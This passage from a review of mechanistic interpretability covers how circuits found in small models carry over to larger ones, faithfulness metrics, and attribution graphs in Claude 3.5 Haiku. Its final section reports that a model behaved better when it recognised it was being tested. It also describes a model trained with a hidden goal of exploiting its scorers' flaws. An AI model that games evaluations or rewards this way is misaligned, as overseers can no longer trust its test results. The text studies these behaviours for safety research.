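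Tigges and colleagues warn that their tasks were simple enough for small models to perform and that harder tasks might be solvable by more algorithms. They also note that the Pythia models share an architecture and training data, which could itself make the circuits similar.

Models can learn different solutions even to a simple task. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes tiny models, trained only on a symbolic version of IOI, that solve it by adding the outputs of two heads. GPT-2 small takes several steps to do something similar. The longer solution may recur in GPT-2 and Pythia because those models must handle many tasks at once.

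### Induction heads across sizes

Researchers have tracked induction heads across a wider range of models than any other component. If "Barnet Council" appears in a text, an induction head raises the score of "Council" the next time "Barnet" appears. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads emerged in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size. This agrees with earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, who found that the heads emerged at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of all sizes.

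The number of heads that contribute to a task varies much more. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, by removing heads one at a time, in order of importance, until a model lost 80% of its ability on a task.

| Model | Heads removed to break induction | Heads removed to break IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | more than 20 | 5 |
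| Pythia 1.4B | 22 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 28 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 1 |

The smallest Pythia model has heads with roughly the right attention pattern, but it couldn't complete the random sequences in this test, so there was no ability for the test to disrupt. Among the other models, family mattered far more than size. Venkatesh attributes this to Qwen2.5's use of grouped query attention, in which several heads share some of their parameters. Many recent models use a similar design, so he suggests that large deployed models may be easier to analyse than people assume.

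The evidence for that is weak. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and procedure, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The counts are hard to compare too, because disabling one shared unit in Qwen2.5 7B affects seven heads. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first layer. Removing it might damage language processing in general, and Venkatesh's comparison, which removed heads from later layers, can't rule this out.

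His IOI counts also measure something different from the count of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, because a task can fail when one head is removed even if 25 others contribute to it.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

The largest model in this group of studies is Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it picks the letter that labels the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it knows which answer is correct.

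"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studies multiple-choice question answering, a task that small models can't do. When models were scored by the letter they gave, Chinchilla was right 68% of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters did no better than guessing. Since there was no small-model circuit to look for in the large one, the study tests whether the methods still work at 70 billion parameters and whether they lead to as complete an explanation as they do in small models.

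The methods worked well for finding components. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head and MLP directly raised the correct letter's score, and found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the positive effect. They then ran Chinchilla on one question while replacing the activations of these 45 components with those from a second question, which recovered most of the model's performance on the second question. The 45 components form only the end of the circuit, and the team investigated the earlier stages less thoroughly.

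The study found "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. They receive information from "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the text of that option. Merullo and colleagues borrowed the name "content gatherer" for the heads in GPT-2 medium because they behave similarly. A kind of component first described in a large model was therefore also found in a small one.

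It was harder to explain how the correct letter heads identify the right letter. Each head matches a signal at the end of the prompt against a signal at each letter, and the team could compress both into three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that these dimensions represent position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should work with any labels. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss in performance. The signal seems to combine a general idea of list position with something specific to the letters A to D.

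Lieberum and colleagues wrote short pseudocode for the heads but considered it only a first approximation. Identifying the heads was therefore much easier than explaining what they represent, which is the kind of question dictionaries are meant to answer.

### How faithfulness depends on the test

Circuit studies agree roughly on what faithfulness means but measure it in different ways. A common formula is

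$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit on its own, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Ablation means replacing an activation with something uninformative, such as zero, an average, or the activation from an altered prompt.

Suppose the full model scores 3.56 and the circuit scores 3.10. If ablating everything gives 0, faithfulness is 87%. If the replacement activations come from a prompt with the opposite answer, ablating everything could give −3.56, and the same circuit score would then give a faithfulness of 94%. In practice, the circuit's score would also change, because the ablated components feed into the circuit.

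*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six such choices, including the type of replacement and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. It compares the methods of several well-known circuit studies and finds that no two are the same. The percentages for GPT-2, Pythia and Chinchilla therefore can't show whether explanations get better or worse with model size.

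Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect of one of these choices. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B. A lenient test keeps all of A's outgoing connections, while a strict test keeps only the one to B. In their experiments, the lenient test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

One remedy is to report several tests together. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores a circuit both by patching the rest of the model with altered activations and by removing it. It also compares each circuit with random ones of the same size, and checks whether the method finds the same circuit in different samples of the data. Applying the same tests to models of increasing size would make their scores comparable.

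### Changing the prompt or the model family

Wang and colleagues used their explanation of the IOI circuit to construct prompts that should make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name. The circuit depends on "John" being the only repeated name, so they added a sentence about Mary having a good day, which repeated "Mary" too. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from less than 1%. Repeating "John" once more instead did not have this effect.

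*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the isolated circuit does better than the full model on prompts that repeat both names. This happens because the circuit includes paths to the duplicate token heads only from the second "John", so it is unaffected by the repetition of "Mary", which lowers the full model's performance. The circuit's higher score is therefore evidence against it as an explanation of the full model.

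The same study also found evidence for reuse. The model used all of the original circuit's components on the new format, and adding 10 connections for the second "Mary" brought the circuit's behaviour close to the model's. For a format with three mentions of "Mary", 20 connections were enough. The circuit's components carried over to the new prompts better than its connections did.

A circuit search can return different circuits even when the task is fixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on copying sequences, where the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four groups by token frequency and searched for a circuit for each group. The circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were larger, which at first suggests that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

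Further tests didn't support this. Connections found only for one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeated searches on the same group produced different circuits that did the same job. The team concludes that search methods return one of many equivalent circuits and don't identify a unique mechanism.

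A larger model may be doing the same computation as a small one even if a search finds different connections in it. If the circuits do match, the one found in the larger model may be just one of several that would pass the test. Tigges and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing the steps of the algorithm separately from the list of connections.

Differences between model families may be greater. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models with about 1 billion parameters and reports that different families produce the same capability through different mechanisms. It calls the question "What is the circuit for capability X" badly formed for these models, much as there is no single protein for vision across vertebrates, octopuses and insects. If this also holds for larger models, the similarity among Pythia circuits can't be assumed to extend to other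 families, such as Claude or GPT, without a separate check.

### Tests on models with 8 billion parameters or more

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) makes comparisons easier by applying the same tasks and scores to several models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used it to test methods for finding circuits in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. They measured faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, and averaged the distance from perfect faithfulness, so a score of 0 is best. The table gives the best score any method achieved.

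| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | – | – | – | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice about colours | – | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Easy science questions | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions | – | – | – | 0.18 |
| IOI, random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Methods could isolate the IOI circuit as well in Llama as in GPT-2 small. A method that failed completely up to 1% of the connections and succeeded completely from 2% onwards would score about 0.015, so a score of 0.01 implies that a small share of the connections is enough. But the same share is a much larger circuit in Llama, which has about seven times as many heads and MLPs as GPT-2 small and therefore roughly 45 times as many possible connections between them.

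The lower rows support the worry about simple tasks. Within Llama, the best score gets steadily worse from arithmetic to the harder science questions. Gemma doesn't show the same trend, and better search methods may narrow the gap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which invited other teams to compete on the benchmark, reports notable gains in locating circuits. But the easy success on IOI doesn't extend to every task that Llama can do.

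Finding where Llama performs IOI also does not show how it does so. The benchmark's second part tests whether particular components carry particular information. For IOI, this was the identity and position of the repeated name, the two signals Wang and colleagues had described. Mueller and colleagues ran this test only on the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, and invited others to find the corresponding heads in the larger models. They also cautioned that GPT-2 small may rely on different mechanisms from models trained on far more data.

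The largest confirmed case therefore depends on what counts as transfer. Among these studies, Pythia 2.8B is the largest model in which researchers checked the steps of the IOI algorithm, and Llama-3.1-8B is the largest in which they located the components and connections for the task. Larger models may have been checked elsewhere. Llama has nearly 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking has 125 times as many as Llama, so these studies cover less than half the distance from GPT-2 small to Kimi on a logarithmic scale.

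The second part of MIB also compared latents with other units, using the open dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On easy science questions, it tested whether swapping selected units between two prompts changed Llama's answer as predicted. Averaged over layers, this worked 74% of the time with latents, 85% with the ordinary entries of the activation vector, and 88% with directions trained for the purpose. Latents generally did no better than ordinary entries on the other tasks either. As in the probing comparisons, the researchers knew in advance which variable they were looking for.

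One study, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), follows circuits made of latents across Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It uses attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another, to find the latents involved when an AI agent writes to, manages and reads from a memory store. It describes these circuits as absent at 0.6 billion parameters. A shared cluster of latents appears at 4 billion and persists at 14 billion, where two different memory systems share 11 of their main latents for reading. As with Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads, the smallest model had no circuit to generalise from.

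## Tracing circuits in production models with incomplete dictionaries

Researchers studying attention heads in GPT-2 small and Chinchilla could usually identify the heads that do a task, but had more trouble explaining what information those heads pass on. Circuits made of latents help because people can interpret many latents, but these circuits can include only what the dictionary contains. In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers that use latents to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight production model, arrives at its answers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tasks such as recalling facts, writing poems and refusing harmful requests.

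### Why circuits need transcoders

To connect an SAE's latents to those of a later layer, a researcher has to trace them through an MLP, where thousands of neurons each apply a nonlinear function. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out that a typical SAE latent combines many neurons. Circuits traced this way either become unmanageably large or fail to separate what the model does on one prompt from what it does in general.

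They explored transcoders as a solution. For an MLP that turns an input $\mathbf{h}$ into an output $\mathbf{h}'$, a transcoder computes

$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}' = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

where $f$ is a cut-off such as ReLU and $\mathbf{z}$ holds the latents' activations. Because a transcoder predicts the MLP's output, its latents can take the place of the MLP's neurons, and researchers no longer have to trace a signal through them.

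With a separate transcoder for every layer, graphs can still be long, because models often strengthen the same signal over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. A cross-layer transcoder shortens such paths because its latents can also write to later layers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{W}_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

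Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$. The seven Copenhagen steps then collapse into latents at layer 1. The drawback is size, because each latent needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to.

### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents to replace every MLP in an 18-layer research model. The most likely next token of this "replacement model" matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easy ones.

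A model that agrees with the original half the time isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalization factors, which rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. The local model uses these recorded values, so attention is frozen.
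2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's latents.
3. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction as a constant. In the graph, these constants are the error nodes.

By construction, the local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however many latents the dictionary lacks. The match is therefore no evidence that the dictionary is good.

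The attribution graph is a diagram of the local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The edges into a latent sum to its total input before the cut-off, apart from any constant bias. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain where they come from.

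Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest dictionary has an average of 235 active latents per token, so a prompt of ten tokens involves over 2,000 latents and possibly millions of edges. A pruning program scores each node by its direct and indirect influence on the output. It keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Researchers label the remaining latents by hand and combine those with similar roles into groups called supernodes.

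The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or activate a group of latents in that model and check whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within an hour or two, though the tests can take longer.

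### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. In the main path, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Separately, latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital groups together activate latents for saying "Austin". The shortcut appears in the graph as direct positive edges from Dallas to Austin.

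The researchers then suppressed each group in the original model by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left the "say a capital" latents largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" latents weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

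The most convincing test used a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, to find latents for California. When the team suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so this result is hard to explain if the Texas latents are only a by-product of reading that word. Similar swaps using places that aren't US states sometimes needed stronger activation.

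The method holds MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the direct effects in the graph appear in the experiment up to that layer. Agreement there doesn't test the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's actual output. Experimenters usually need to push latents well below zero instead of just switching them off, which suggests that the identified latents account for only part of the mechanism.

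### How much of Haiku the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is the researchers' own judgement of a method they built, on prompts they chose.

The two dictionaries allow a rough comparison across model sizes:

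| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the largest transcoder, all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Average active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has three times as many latents as the smaller model's and uses more of them on each token, yet its error is nearly twice as high. We would expect this if larger models need wider dictionaries, as OpenAI found for SAEs. But the team set sparsity differently for the two models and included fine-tuning data only for Haiku, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of model size.

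Error affects a graph more when the error nodes have more influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", the score in the 18-layer model was 0.61, so 39% of the influence began at error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, 63% began at error nodes. These figures come from a single prompt. Averaged over many prompts, the scores also improved with more latents, with diminishing returns.

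### What happens when a latent is missing

Suppose the Dallas graph is correct and the latent for saying "Austin" has a total input of 10. Texas supplies 6, "say a capital" supplies 3, and the direct path from Dallas supplies 1. If we train another dictionary without Texas latents, the original model still represents Texas, so the 6 units have to come from somewhere else in the new graph. The table shows three simplified possibilities with made-up numbers.

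| Input to "say Austin" | Complete dictionary | Error node | Broader latent | False direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 6 | – | – | – |
| Southern US states | – | – | 4 | – |
| "Say a capital" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dallas, directly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Error node | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the transcoder reproduces none of the Texas signal, the error node supplies all of it. The graph then shows where the missing 6 units enter but can't connect them to Dallas, because error nodes have no inputs. Ameisen and colleagues saw an extreme case when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had set off the refusal.

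If the dictionary has no latent for Texas, a broader latent, such as one for southern US states, may reproduce part of the signal. The graph then looks more complete than it would if the signal were left in an error node, but the label is wrong. Suppressing the broader latent would still make "Austin" less likely, so an intervention can seem to confirm the labeled step even though the model used more specific information. Feature absorption can similarly distort a graph by moving part of a general concept into latents for specific words.

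Training could also lead the transcoder's Dallas latents to write the missing Texas signal directly into later layers. The model would then appear in the graph to have memorised the answer. Suppressing the Dallas latents wouldn't reveal the mistake, because Dallas does cause the answer in the original model, by way of Texas.

False direct paths can arise even if the dictionary has plenty of latents. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical model with a known circuit, where the cross-layer transcoder represented a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps. As with absorption, common sparsity penalties favoured this solution, because one latent that writes to two layers can incur a smaller penalty than two latents that write to one layer each. The post also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where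 per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes yielded sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

Missing latents hinder circuit tracing more than searches for single concepts, because tracing a chain requires a latent for every step. If a dictionary has each required latent with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, a two-step chain is complete 81% of the time and a seven-step chain only 48% of the time. At 60%, roughly the coverage that Templeton and colleagues found for London boroughs, a three-step chain is complete only 22% of the time. Cross-layer transcoders help by shortening chains, but they also hide any real back-and-forth between layers, such as that between the Copenhagen and Denmark latents, which reinforce one another in the per-layer graph.

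When researchers find no latent for a concept, they can't always tell whether the dictionary is missing it or the model doesn't use the concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline before the model began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found such latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the dictionary may have lacked the right latents, or the model may not have planned ahead.

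### Problems that more latents would not solve

Some features may be spread over several layers, which is called cross-layer superposition. Training rewards a model for its final output, so it makes little difference whether one MLP writes a feature or three successive MLPs each write part of it. In the second case, a dictionary for one MLP captures only part of the feature, and widening the dictionary doesn't recover the rest. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream partly because it adds up the output of earlier layers, but a dictionary at the middle layer still misses whatever later layers contribute. Cross-layer transcoders address the problem more directly, but they may show direct paths that don't exist in the model.

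Because attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, they also can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Haiku's attribution graph shows that information moved from "Sally" to the output, but not why the head attended to "Sally". Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that fires on the correct option but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A complete dictionary of MLP latents wouldn't help, because this selection happens in the attention layers.

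The graphs also leave out inactive latents. Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer a question. They are on by default, and recognising a famous name switches them off. To explain why the model invents an answer about a less familiar person, a researcher needs to know why those latents were off, but the graph omits them. Lindsey and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

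Attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time. A general wiring diagram would need the connections between all latents, but interference makes most of those connections hard to interpret. With millions of latents sharing one residual stream, two unrelated latents can have a strong connection just because their directions overlap. If they never fire together, the connection has no effect on the model. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, Ameisen and colleagues found many unused connections even among the strongest positive ones in the 18-layer model.

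Adding latents should make interference worse. If all directions were random in 8,192 dimensions, a given latent would overlap with about 180 of 30 million others at a cosine above 0.05 in size. With a billion others, the number would be about 6,000. The team tried to remove interference by weighting each connection according to how often its two latents fire together:

$$V^{\text{weighted}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

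Here $V_{ij}$ is the raw connection from latent $i$ to latent $j$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over text. Many more of the strongest connections made sense after this adjustment. But the method undervalues connections through which one latent keeps another switched off. It also needs enough text to observe each pair, so it works poorly for rare latents.

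A replacement model can also respond to changes differently from the original, even if it gives the same output. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both versions of the 18-layer model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse. The differences grew over the following layers, which is a reason to trust short paths in a graph more than long ones.

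People can also misread latents that are in the dictionary. On two-digit sums, the team could check a latent against all 10,000 possible problems. They had thought one latent detected sums ending in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. No such complete check exists for a latent labelled "harmful request".

### Replications on open models

Open tools now let other groups use the method. *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs for models with existing transcoders, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism researchers already understood. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, which handles images as well as text.

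Qwen-3 14B is the largest open model whose circuits these studies traced. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used per-layer transcoders to trace circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to produce "an" before "accountant". Only the 14B model reliably produced "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest models always produced "a".

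In the 14B model, latents for the planned word activated latents for saying "a" or "an". Switching off the planning latents made the model worse at choosing "an". The 4B and 8B models also had planning latents, and multiplying their activations by five corrected many of the models' mistakes. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other latents fixed, so the planning latents mostly act through intermediate latents rather than by directly favoring "an".

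The poetry result carried over less well. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half of the couplets and often identified a rhyme in advance, but unlike Haiku, they seldom used it to shape the words leading up to it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the planning latents on the newline in seven combinations of open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters) and open cross-layer transcoders. In Haiku, changing the planned word had an effect only at the newline. In the open models, injecting a different rhyme worked only at or just before the last token of the prompt, where the rhyme came next. The new word's probability rose enough to affect the generated text in only two combinations, reaching 0.48 and 0.85.

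These transcoders are much smaller than Haiku's, so missing latents could explain the result. Jacopin says they are ten to two thousand times narrower, but he seems to get the upper figure by comparing Haiku's total with the latents in a single layer. The narrowest one, for Gemma 2 2B, has about 426,000 latents across all layers, roughly one-seventieth of Haiku's total. He also had to choose latents by the words they promote, which favours latents that produce a word over those used to plan one.

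His final test avoids both problems by using no dictionary. He replaced the entire residual stream at the newline, at every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. If these models had stored a plan at the newline, the replacement should have transferred the other poem's plan, whether or not a dictionary had latents for it. Missing latents therefore can't account for the whole difference from Haiku, and the small models probably don't plan there. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, not a refutation. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Haiku.

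### Training a model to have readable circuits

Researchers can avoid a dictionary by training a model whose parts are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, does this by forcing most of the model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, the team then removed every part the model didn't need and studied the rest.

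One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies that information to the end of the string. The circuit consists of the model's own neurons and weights, so it has no reconstruction error or error nodes.

At a fixed size, making a model's weights sparser makes the model easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but OpenAI had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has. Researchers also have to build a new model to use this method, so they can't apply it directly to one already in use. OpenAI has preliminary results on linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, but any such link would again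 be an approximation and could leave out part of what the dense model does.

### Interpretability in system cards

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card included a search for signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. The team looked for latents that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour over the course of training, and found several related to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often on some tests, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the tests.

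This didn't require a complete dictionary, because the team needed to find only some of the relevant latents, and the change in behaviour showed that these mattered. If others were missing, the effect of test recognition could be larger than measured, but the warning would still be valid. Researchers can also find a direction for a concept they already have in mind without a dictionary, by comparing activations on contrasting prompts.

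Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Latents for the scoring flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even on unrelated subjects. Suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". In the graph, however, most of the push towards chocolate came from other paths, so these latents explained only part of the behaviour. The researchers also knew in advance that the model had this goal.

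A claim that a model has no dangerous goal is much harder to support, because it depends on what the search could have missed. Lindsey and colleagues think their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation. They say that finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking the model was safe.
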